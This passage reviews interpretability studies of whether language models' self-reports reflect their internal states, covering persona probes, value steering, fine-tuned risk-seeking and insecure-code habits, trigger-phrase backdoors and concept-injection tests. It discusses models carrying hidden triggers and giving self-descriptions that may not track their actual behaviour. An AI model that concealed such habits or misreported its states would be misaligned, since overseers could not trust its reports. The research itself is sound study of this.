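Gilg and colleagues looked for a general pull toward the Assistant's preferences and found that the probes leaned just as much toward the mathematician's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant beneath the other personas. Some people suspect more broadly that a single agent with its own preferences underlies all the personas, and the test could have missed such an agent if its preferences resembled none of the seven personas'.

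Most of these personas came from prompts, and results for fine-tuned personas are mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers created with LoRA adapters. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the original probe's predictions correlated −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. A new probe trained on the sadist reached a correlation of 0.71, so the sadist's preferences were readable, but mostly along a different direction. Qwen, the larger model, may keep its personas more separate, or this kind of fine-tuning may create preferences in a new place in the network.

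A related problem affects any probe that researchers validate in one setting and use in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that activations can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, and that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The meaning of a direction can depend on the role the model is playing.

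### Values from training and values from a prompt

If a prompted villain and a fine-tuned one can differ internally, the same may be true of more ordinary values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values models express on their own with values a prompt tells them to express. They used ten values from a standard psychological theory, including benevolence, power, tradition and achievement.

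The researchers gave models 26,334 questions from real conversations, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular value. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each condition, they averaged the activations over the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over those that did not. This produced two vectors for each value, one from unprompted and one from prompted answers.

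The two vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions. Han and colleagues removed the overlap to test whether the rest mattered. For vectors *a* and *b*, the remainder of *a* is *a* − (*a*·*b* / *b*·*b*)*b*, the part of *a* at right angles to *b*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with each whole vector and each remainder, then measured how strongly the model expressed the value on a questionnaire and in free answers. The figures are averages over ten values and five languages.

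| Vector added | Change on the questionnaire (6-point scale) | Change in free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From unprompted answers | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| From unprompted answers, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| From prompted answers | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| From prompted answers, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the overlap between the two vectors was removed, the unprompted vector lost almost three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire and the prompted vector only about a quarter, which suggests that prompting adds something of its own. In free answers, each lost about half, so this imbalance may depend on the format. Some of the loss may also occur because removing the overlap leaves a shorter vector, which has a weaker effect. Both remainders still had an effect in both formats, so neither vector is just a copy of the other.

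Han and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the units within a layer whose outputs add to the residual stream. Under every selection rule they tried, more of the relevant neurons contributed to the shared direction than to either of the separate directions. Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.39 for neurons specific to unprompted values and 0.86 for those specific to prompted ones. In a much smaller Qwen model, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score, so the result may not hold at every size.

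The unprompted part seems to make wording more varied, while the prompted part seems to be involved in following instructions in general. Two models could therefore give equally traditional answers for partly different reasons, one mainly because of its training and the other mainly because of its prompt.

This study does better on the test of alteration than on the test of change. Steering affected behavior as well as answers to questions about values. On a benchmark of power-seeking, the vectors for power raised the score by 7 to 11%, and those for benevolence lowered it by about 3%. But the unprompted vectors come from comparing answers to different questions. One example for achievement contrasts advice on getting a higher salary with advice on not measuring one's worth by productivity. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of the accidental variation, but if questions about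 careers usually get answers that express achievement, the achievement vector may partly encode the topic of careers.

### Whether reports draw on the same basis

Both studies changed what models said about themselves. Han and colleagues used a questionnaire in which the model rates how much it resembles a described person, so a higher score is itself a report of the model's values. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, and its answer went from 0 when they steered downward to 12 when they steered upward.

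These results show that a strong enough push along such a direction can change a report, but not that the model uses the direction when it describes itself without steering. Steering changes the input to everything the network computes afterwards, and at the upper extreme Gemma also began turning down work as beneath it. A general shift in attitude could raise a self-rating even if ordinary self-ratings come from stock phrases about helpful assistants. Neither study tested whether a model's report changes when its preference changes without steering, or whether the report would stay the same if researchers blocked the preference from influencing it. The influence may also be weak for some preferences. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that steering along directions built from models' choices strongly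 changed how much risk the models took but hardly changed how they described their attitude to risk.

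## Why models can name habits that fine-tuning gave them

If steering a model changes its self-reports, the change may reveal little about how the model normally produces them. Fine-tuning allows a different test, in which researchers train a model to make a certain kind of choice, leave self-description out of the training, and then ask the model what it tends to do.

### Risky choices and insecure code

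Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Tell Me About Yourself*. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned models on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a safe option and a risky one. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, which repeats the experiment on a smaller model, gives the example of choosing which of two memes to post. Meme A will certainly get 100 likes, and Meme B will get either 1,000 likes or none. The model answers with a single letter, and the letter of the risky option varies at random, so always answering "B" would not consistently select the risky option.

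Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, notes in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026) that the training data never mentioned risk. The fine-tuned models could still name the habit. In an example Lindsey quotes, a model was asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and these models described their code as insecure.

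General knowledge about AI assistants can't explain these self-descriptions. A copy of the model trained on the risky answers and a copy trained on the safe ones have the same knowledge about assistants, but they describe themselves in opposite ways.

Evans calls the result out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that isn't in its prompt. For example, without first writing down the year Taylor Swift was born, a model may correctly name that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. Similarly, models fine-tuned only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function can sometimes state the function in words.

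The interim report used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. After fine-tuning, the model made the kind of choice it was trained to make on about 97% of questions it had not seen, and its answers to ten questions about its own attitude to risk shifted the same way. But the researchers asked these questions as plain text, whereas Betley and colleagues had used a chat format. In a chat, the model tends to answer that it is a language model and has no personality. The researchers also compared only the probabilities of a risky and a safe answer. The result shows that training changed which self-description was more likely, but not that the default Assistant would volunteer that description to a user.

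### One direction for the habit and its description

It is not obvious how practice at choosing letters could teach a model a word for what it is doing. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the answer in the LoRA adapters that carry the training. Where one of the network's matrices *W* would turn an input vector *x* into *Wx*, the adapted network computes

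*h* = (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*,

where *A* and *B* are the two thin matrices, *r* is the adapter's rank and *α* is a fixed number that sets its strength. The adapter therefore adds (*α*/*r*)*BAx* to the original result. At a high rank, this addition could point in a different direction for every input.

Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors it added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training question about gambling and 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson. They compared these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For nearly all pairs, the similarity had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter was therefore pushing the activations along nearly the same line in both texts, much as steering does.

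They then replaced the adapter with a single vector trained on the same choices. Adding this vector to the activations changed the model's self-descriptions at least as well as the adapter had. According to the interim report, the vector also did slightly better than the adapter on new choices.

Some of these vectors are partly readable. The researchers took the vector from the safe model's adapter and multiplied it by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada, but also "clarinet". The lowest-scoring tokens included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The vector they trained directly was harder to read, and its cosine similarity with the adapter's vector was only about 0.5, so more than one direction can produce the habit.

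Wang and colleagues suggest, in what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the network already has a representation of risk from its earlier training, which it uses in many tasks. Fine-tuning on risky choices would then push the activations towards that representation. Because the network also uses it to answer questions about risk, the model's self-description would change too.

This could explain an apparent conflict with the results of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose choice-based directions hardly changed self-descriptions. They built each direction from decisions in a single game, and it kept only 7% of its effect in another. Such a direction may represent little more than "turn over more cards". Betley and colleagues' questions covered many kinds of situation, so a vector that worked for all of them probably had to represent something more general.

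In the interim report, the researchers also tested whether self-description has a mechanism of its own. They added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, and it affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. Removing the word "you" from the self-description questions made little difference. The researchers interpret both results as evidence against a separate mechanism for self-awareness. But the second result also suggests that the vector changes answers about risk in general, including "I am risk-seeking." Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of questions about "you" with questions about AI agents in general raised a similar doubt.

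Gemma could not report one habit that it had learned almost perfectly, which was to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to do the same could to some extent report having such a trigger. In the interim report, the original model claimed to have a trigger at least as often as the models that really had one. The report suggests that Gemma may be too small, or that the earlier success was luck.

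Even this conditional habit needed only one constant vector. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector makes the network attend to the trigger phrase, whose activations then push it towards risk. If so, the vector encodes what to attend to more than it encodes risk, and the network would have no inclination to report when asked a question without the trigger. A network may also have no existing representation of "takes risks after this phrase", though it has one of risk-taking.

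### How little training is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the adapter to rank 1 and placed it on one layer. *A* is then a single row and *B* a single column, so *Ax* is a number and the adapter always adds a multiple of *B*. The input affects only the size and sign of that multiple.

The tests covered models trained to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. The table gives the share of answers classified as self-aware, meaning that the model correctly described its trained habit.

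| What they added to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Single vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Single vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest adapter did about as well as the largest on risk and insecure code, and somewhat worse on the word game. The three tasks used different models, so we can't use the scores to judge which habit is easiest to describe.

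Bozoukov and colleagues write that a single vector recovers nearly all of the fine-tuning's behavioral effect, but these scores measure only how the model describes itself. The questions about code include "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A vector that made a model call its code insecure while it still wrote secure code would score just as well. The researchers trained the vectors in the last row on examples of the habit itself, so those vectors probably changed the model's behavior too, but the tables don't show by how much.

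Steering can change how a model describes itself without changing what it chooses. Kocielnik and colleagues built steering directions from descriptions of risk-takers and of broader personality types. These directions clearly shifted models' self-ratings in 31 of 40 comparisons but their choices in none. Wang and colleagues tested both choices and self-descriptions for risk. The evidence that one vector produces both the behavior and the self-description is weaker for insecure code and the word game.

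Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether there is a general direction for self-awareness, and concluded that self-awareness is specific to each domain. They trained one model on risk and a copy of it on insecure code, and the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Removing from the risk vectors whatever they shared with the code vectors left the risk scores at 0.92 or higher. The code vectors produced self-descriptions about risk only about 10% of the time. They suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas".

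The low similarities don't establish this. There is no obvious reason for a vector that makes a model gamble to resemble one that makes it write bad code, even if the model uses the same machinery to describe both habits. That machinery could be in the original weights, which the fine-tuning didn't change. Vectors for the same habit can also differ a lot. When Wang and colleagues retrained vectors for a single mathematical function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had low similarity.

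### Two routes from training to report

These experiments show that a model can accurately describe a habit when its training contained examples of the habit but no descriptions of it. They don't show whether the habit causes the description. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) interpret Betley and colleagues' result to mean that either the models have introspective access to their tendencies or, at minimum, the training that made them risk-seeking also made them describe themselves as risk-seeking.

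Morris and Plunkett draw these possibilities as two causal diagrams. In the one researchers hope for, an arrow runs from the intervention (here, fine-tuning) to the internal state, and another from the state to the report, so the intervention can affect the report only by changing the state. In the other, which shows causal bypassing, the intervention still changes the state, but a separate arrow runs directly from the intervention to the report. Under both diagrams, a model trained to take risks will call itself risk-seeking.

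The two explanations differ on what would happen if the model stopped being risk-seeking. If the model's report depends on the habit, the report would change. With causal bypassing, the model would still call itself risk-seeking, because training had stored that description separately. Plunkett and colleagues call this "cached self-knowledge" in their summary of *Self-Interpretability*. Betley and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that the habit and the report were "two different effects of the same training data".

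One vector can change both a model's choices and its self-descriptions, which makes separate storage less likely but doesn't exclude it. Kocielnik and colleagues added together two vectors, one that changed choices and one that changed self-descriptions, and the sum changed both. When they reversed one of the two, the models' reports and choices usually pointed in opposite directions. A vector from fine-tuning could be a sum of this kind. But Wang and colleagues trained theirs only on choices. A component that affected only self-descriptions would not have improved those choices, so training would not have favored it unless something in the network already linked self-descriptions to choices.

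Derek Shiller suggests in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that fine-tuning might give a model a representation such as "the assistant likes risks", or even "everyone likes risks", which the model then uses both to make choices and to describe itself. Shiller compares this to a text predictor writing lines for Spider-Man. In one scene, a reporter asks Spider-Man whether justice matters more than self-indulgence. In another, the Green Goblin proposes that they rule the town together. The predictor can write both replies from what it has learned about Spider-Man, without examining any preference of its own.

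Shiller doesn't count this as introspection, because the model never represents its own mental states. The model's report would still be grounded in the sense used here if this representation causes the model's risk-taking. Removing the representation would then change both the choices and the description, whereas a cached description would stay the same.

Lindsey reads the same experiments more favorably. He thinks that Betley and colleagues' result requires models to use privileged access to their internals, and that Wang and colleagues' vector suggests an at least partly introspective mechanism. The models must use something inside themselves, since nothing in the prompt reveals the habit. But an outsider who read the 288 training answers could also say that the model was risk-seeking, so an accurate answer about such an obvious habit doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

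To decide between these accounts, researchers would need to remove only what the model's choices depend on, then ask it about itself again. Deleting the trained vector would remove everything fine-tuning added, including any cached description, so the model's report would change whichever account is true. Atkinson and colleagues come closer to this test by comparing which trained weights matter for choices and which for reports.

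### What happens in unfamiliar situations

A cached description of a model's habits is as accurate as a grounded one on the kinds of question the model was trained on, so which one the model gives may not matter to someone who only asks those questions. The two differ in accuracy in situations that the training didn't cover.

Suppose fine-tuning on questions about memes and lotteries taught a model to take risks, and a hospital then used it to manage drug supplies. The model might be cautious there because other training about medical safety outweighs the habit. The cached self-description "I am risk-seeking" would then be false, but a report that depended on what was driving the current choices could be right. Reports based on the shared representation that Shiller describes would reflect any change in that representation, but they would be wrong wherever something else overrode it.

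Morris and Plunkett claim only that grounded reports could in principle be more reliable in new situations, and these experiments did not test that. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this untrained self-awareness as unreliable even when the situation has not changed, and some fine-tuned models describe their habits incorrectly.

When Morris and Plunkett first published their argument, they thought only one experiment had effectively ruled out causal bypassing. This was Lindsey's concept injection, in which the model must say whether it notices an injected thought. A vector for text in capital letters, for example, has nothing to do with the idea of injection, so they saw no way for it to make the model answer "yes" except through the model's altered state.

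Shiller suggested that the injected vector may act as an impulse to talk about the concept, not just as a thought of it. If a model inclined to mention tomatoes is asked whether it has a favorite painting, it might choose Warhol's soup cans. If it is asked about injected thoughts, answering "yes" gives it an opening to bring up tomatoes. Since models can plan ahead in what they write, the "yes" could come from the impulse without any recognition that something had been injected. Morris and Plunkett have since added a note to their post saying that the experiment might not avoid the problem after all.

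At Shiller's suggestion, Lindsey tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected no injection. A model inclined to mention tomatoes could now do so after saying "no", but the results barely changed. This counts against Shiller's explanation, though he thinks both he and Lindsey could be wrong about why the injection changes the answer.

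## Whether models can read their own internal states

A model that calls itself risk-seeking after fine-tuning may be repeating a description it learned in training. Concept injection tests more directly whether a model's reports can depend on its current activations. Researchers add a known concept to the activations and compare it with what the model reports.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

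Lindsey published the first results in October 2025, using nine Claude models of that time. To find a direction for "bread", he gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words).

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread.

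Next, Lindsey told the model in a prompt that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a multiple of *v* to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question through the answer. On control trials, he added nothing. The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so the model couldn't tell them apart by reading the prompt.

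An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failure of this kind, a model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then said it had detected a thought about amphitheaters.

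Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and the other models less often. Anthropic's released models never claimed an injection in 100 control trials. The 20% is a best case, measured at the most effective injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Models often missed weaker injections, while very strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes a model denied the injection while showing its influence. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

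The explanation in the prompt also helped. Without it, when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers pointed to the injected concept. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had noticed something and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 may have made up its descriptions of how the injected thoughts felt.

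Lindsey also ran a more natural test that didn't mention injections. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if he had injected the "bread" direction into its activations before the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

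### What switches the report on

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce these reports. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts with no false alarms. The researchers used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate parts of a network, to make the computation easier to follow. A transcoder breaks a computation into many features, each responding to a particular kind of content.

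Some features, which Macar and colleagues call gates, push the model towards answering "No". They are most active when nothing has been injected. Other features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates. These "evidence carriers" differ from concept to concept. Features for geological terms respond to "granite", for example, while others respond to interjections and changes of tone. Suppressing the gates weakens the default "No", so the model can report a thought.

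The researchers tested this account by leaving the injection in place and resetting the top 200 gates to their normal, uninjected levels. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they began the model's answer for it with a statement that it had detected a thought about something, it named the concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the reset. Most of the information about the concept was still available, even though the model rarely reported detecting anything. Removing the features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

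There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, so removing a few of them has little effect. Removing all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

This arrangement seems to come from post-training. Before it, Gemma claimed an injection in about 42% of control trials, at least as often as in trials that had one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after a stage that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it.

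Post-training may also make models report less than they could. Macar and colleagues removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests. At a weaker injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied injections, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of them, which weakened in the final layers. Adding information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

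Making a model more likely to report an injected concept doesn't always make its reports more accurate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process both images and text, then added a direction that encourages reports of injections. With one prompt, this led the model to report concepts it had not mentioned before, and it reported the injected concept correctly in 39% of trials. With another, it mainly produced false alarms, in which the model claimed to be thinking of "apple" or "happiness". With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model said it saw the injected concept in the picture in 49% of trials and correctly reported it as a thought in only 3%.

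### Where the injection is

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Jiahong Zou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept into the activations at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with the label of that word or with "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue.

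The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's stream to another's. In each of three models, they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
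| "None" without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| "None" after an injection | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| "None" after an injection, with the gate heads reset | 82% | 61% | 81% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. But the researchers tested each model only on concepts from the 300 on which it had done best, so the models would do worse on arbitrary concepts.

When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" almost as often as they did in runs without an injection. Most of this effect remained even when the router heads were given information about the position. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate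 heads' position in 3 to 5%.

These gate heads differ from the gates that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. Those gates were in the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token's vector separately, and switching off attention in any one layer hardly affected detection. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can't say which word contains the injection unless information travels from that word to the end of the prompt. In both cases, the network can carry information about an injection while other components stop the model from reporting it.

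### Odd activations and odd text

A report can depend on the activations even if nothing in the network represents them as the network's own. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain size. The rule could be accurate, and its output would have the right cause, but it would not be monitoring the network in any richer sense. They want evidence of a second-order representation, meaning one that is about another of the model's states. This requirement is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation.

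Singh and colleagues also point out that two explanations fit Lindsey's results equally well. The model may detect that someone has altered its activations, or only that something about the situation is unusual. Lindsey's trials can't separate the two, because every injection trial involves both an alteration and an unusual situation, and the control trials involve neither. So Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and filled the start of the prompt with orders such as "Think about sushi constantly".

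When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B answered "injection" on 48.5% of the gaslight trials, but on only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. It never gave that answer on ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also answered "injection" on many gaslight trials.

This version of the test is a little unfair to the models. If a prompt orders a model to think about sushi constantly, "you injected a thought" reasonably describes what happened, and the model has no better answer to choose. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. None of the models could reliably tell prompt manipulation from an injected thought.

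The details for Llama 3.1 70B are more mixed than that result suggests. With one wording of the three-way question, it answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

After a real injection, the model was about as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to the injection. But it detected some kind of interference in 78% of injection trials and only 45% of gaslight trials. If it were detecting oddity in general, it should have detected a page of orders to talk about sushi at least as often. The comparison somewhat favors injections, because the researchers had picked the layer and strength at which each model detected them best. With the researchers' other wording, Llama mostly answered "injection"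 and performed near chance.

The layer at which researchers inject the concept may also matter. Singh and colleagues got all their best results by injecting at layer 8 or earlier, whereas Lindsey injected more than halfway through the network, as did Macar and colleagues. Early activations are still close to the input words, so injecting there might resemble changing the text.

Zou and colleagues, who also injected in early layers, found some evidence against this. When they replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models named that position in at most 11% of trials. When they injected random directions of the same size, the models reported a position about as often as they did with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what the researchers injected, not to just any disturbance.

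That comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers selected them, but not the random directions, for being easy to locate. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 sometimes reported random vectors when he made them much larger, in 9 of 100 trials. A model might have a general detector for disturbances that works only along directions the network normally uses.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change through a route inside the model. Singh and colleagues require more, and say that even passing their three-way test would not meet their standard. They conclude that success in the two-way test can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. The weaker definition is enough for the question of grounding. The report "Something has changed" is grounded if a change in the activations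 causes it, though it is much less informative than "I am thinking about bread".

### Replications and simpler explanations

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to questions in general. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Godet on Mistral 22B. Injections raised the chance of "yes" about as much for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

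Macar and colleagues also tested whether a bias towards "yes" could explain Gemma's reports of injected concepts. They injected the difference between two concept vectors, then injected its opposite. If detection depended only on a single direction towards "yes", at most one of the two could trigger a report. For concepts that Gemma detected easily, both triggered a report in 23% of pairs. Godet also found above-chance detection on a task without a yes-or-no answer. A bias towards "yes" is therefore a good explanation of some results in some models, but it can't explain all of them.

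Attempts to repeat the original experiment on open models have had very uneven results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. Yet Singh and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3.1 70B detected injections so well that, by this test, it would count as substantially more introspective than the Claude models Lindsey tested. They take this as a reason to doubt that the test measures introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* attributes the effect in several open models partly to shifts in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. An injection that made a model less certain of its usual "no" could produce a "yes" even if the model didn't recognize the concept.

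*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) is the broadest review of these findings. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. One factor he examined was many assistants' habit of denying that they have mental states. A model with this habit might answer "no" whatever its activations contain, so a change that weakened the habit could look like better introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such factors can explain much of the apparent effect and generally weaken the case for introspection.

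Shiller considers the question unsettled. The models most likely to be able to read their own states belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter their activations, so outsiders can't directly check Lindsey's results on Claude. But he argues that because similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, researchers inside those companies now need to show that their models are different. This seems right for claims that models understand their own states. The finding that internal changes can cause models to report a change is better supported, because Macar and colleagues and Zou and colleagues traced the components involved and altered the reports by resetting those components.

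### Reporting a number from the activations

Researchers have also asked models to report a quantity in their activations that nobody injected. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Ji-An and colleagues measured how far a model's activations extended along a chosen direction as it read short descriptions of actions. They labelled each description "high" or "low" accordingly, showed the model many labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The models did much better than chance, which suggested that they could read their own activations.

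However, a direction in the activations usually corresponds to something in the text. One of the directions separated acceptable acts, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her", from wrong ones, such as telling it "I hated her". A model could learn to label these examples by judging the acts, without access to its activations.

Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before finding the direction. The new direction still gave every description a score, but the score was unrelated to morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For other directions, which captured the largest variation among the activations, a simple classifier given only the input words' initial vectors did at least as well as the models.

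The same problem arises when someone asks a model to rate its own state, such as its willingness to do a task. If the ratings match a probe's readings, both may just reflect the task description. To rule this out, researchers must change the state while keeping the text fixed, as Gilg and colleagues did when they steered Gemma's self-ratings.

### From a passing state to a lasting value

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) studies whether models have access to their own policies, the patterns by which they respond to different inputs, which are closer to values. Its tests are designed to exclude answers that an outsider could infer or that the model could work out by writing a trial response. It finds that frontier models have privileged access to their policies without special training, and it attributes this to a pattern of attention it calls "attention diffusion". Blandfort and Pawar's result was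 less favourable. They found that models predicted their own behaviour barely better than other models did. The two findings may be compatible, because *Me, Myself, and π* also found that success on one task did not readily carry over to another.

Concept injection is a less direct test of whether models can report their values, because the injected vector is present while the model answers the question about it. A value is a standing tendency, and the part of the network it rests on may not be active when someone asks about it. If a user asks a model whether it prefers caution to risk, for example, the prompt contains no gamble to evaluate, so the activations that would lead the model to choose a sure payment may be absent. Singh and colleagues similarly note that experiments on trained preferences, such as those of Plunkett and colleagues, concern stable traits rather than the computation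 in a single pass through the network.

Detection also seems to work by comparison with the model's normal state. The gates in Gemma keep the answer at "No" until something disturbs them, but a preference that has been in the weights since training is part of the normal state, so it doesn't disturb them. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, and found that it raised detection of other injected concepts by about 75 percentage points. When nothing else was injected, the model still answered that it detected nothing, even though the trained vector was present. They had trained the vector to produce this answer, so the result doesn't show that Gemma could never have noticed it. But it does show that a model can detect temporary changes well without reporting a permanent one.

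A model that describes a habit it acquired in fine-tuning, such as taking risks, probably isn't noticing that it has changed. If the training works through a representation of risk that the network already had, the model could describe the habit even if it failed every injection test.

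## Reports and choices that use the same weights

A model trained to take risks needs only one word to describe the habit, and it may get that word from a representation of risk it learned earlier in training. Plunkett and colleagues set a harder task by training models on preferences that take five numbers to describe and that no text mentions. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same task to compare the parts of the network that matter for a model's choices with the parts that matter for its reports.

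### Five hidden numbers

In this task, a model makes choices for invented or fictional characters. Macbeth always chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differ on the same five attributes each time, such as the floor area and ceiling height of a condo. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random number between −100 and 100, which is the character's attribute weight (not to be confused with the network's weights). A character with attribute weights *pᵢ* gives an option *x* the utility

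*U*(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute *i* can take. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so that decibels and dollars count equally before the weights apply. The character picks the option with the higher utility.

One of Atkinson and colleagues' characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. All the numbers in this example are invented.

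| Attribute and range | Gregor's weight | Machine A | Machine B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 decibels | −100 | 50 | 60 | −25 | −50 |
| Price, $300–1,300 | 40 | 500 | 1,100 | 8 | 32 |
| Capacity, 5–10 kg | −20 | 8 | 6 | −12 | −4 |
| Spin speed, 800–1,600 rpm | 60 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 30 | 45 |
| Warranty, 0–10 years | 20 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Utility | | | | 5 | 33 |

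Gregor picks machine B, although it is noisier, smaller and more than twice as expensive. His random weights make him favor higher prices and smaller machines. The training example contains the two descriptions and the answer "B", but not the weights.

After training on many such choices, the model chooses between new machines, and the researchers find the five weights that best predict its choices. Suppose these fitted weights are −100, 50, −30, 70 and 10. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and it answers −70, −20, 10, 60 and 20. Both lists average zero, so their correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the sums of squares:

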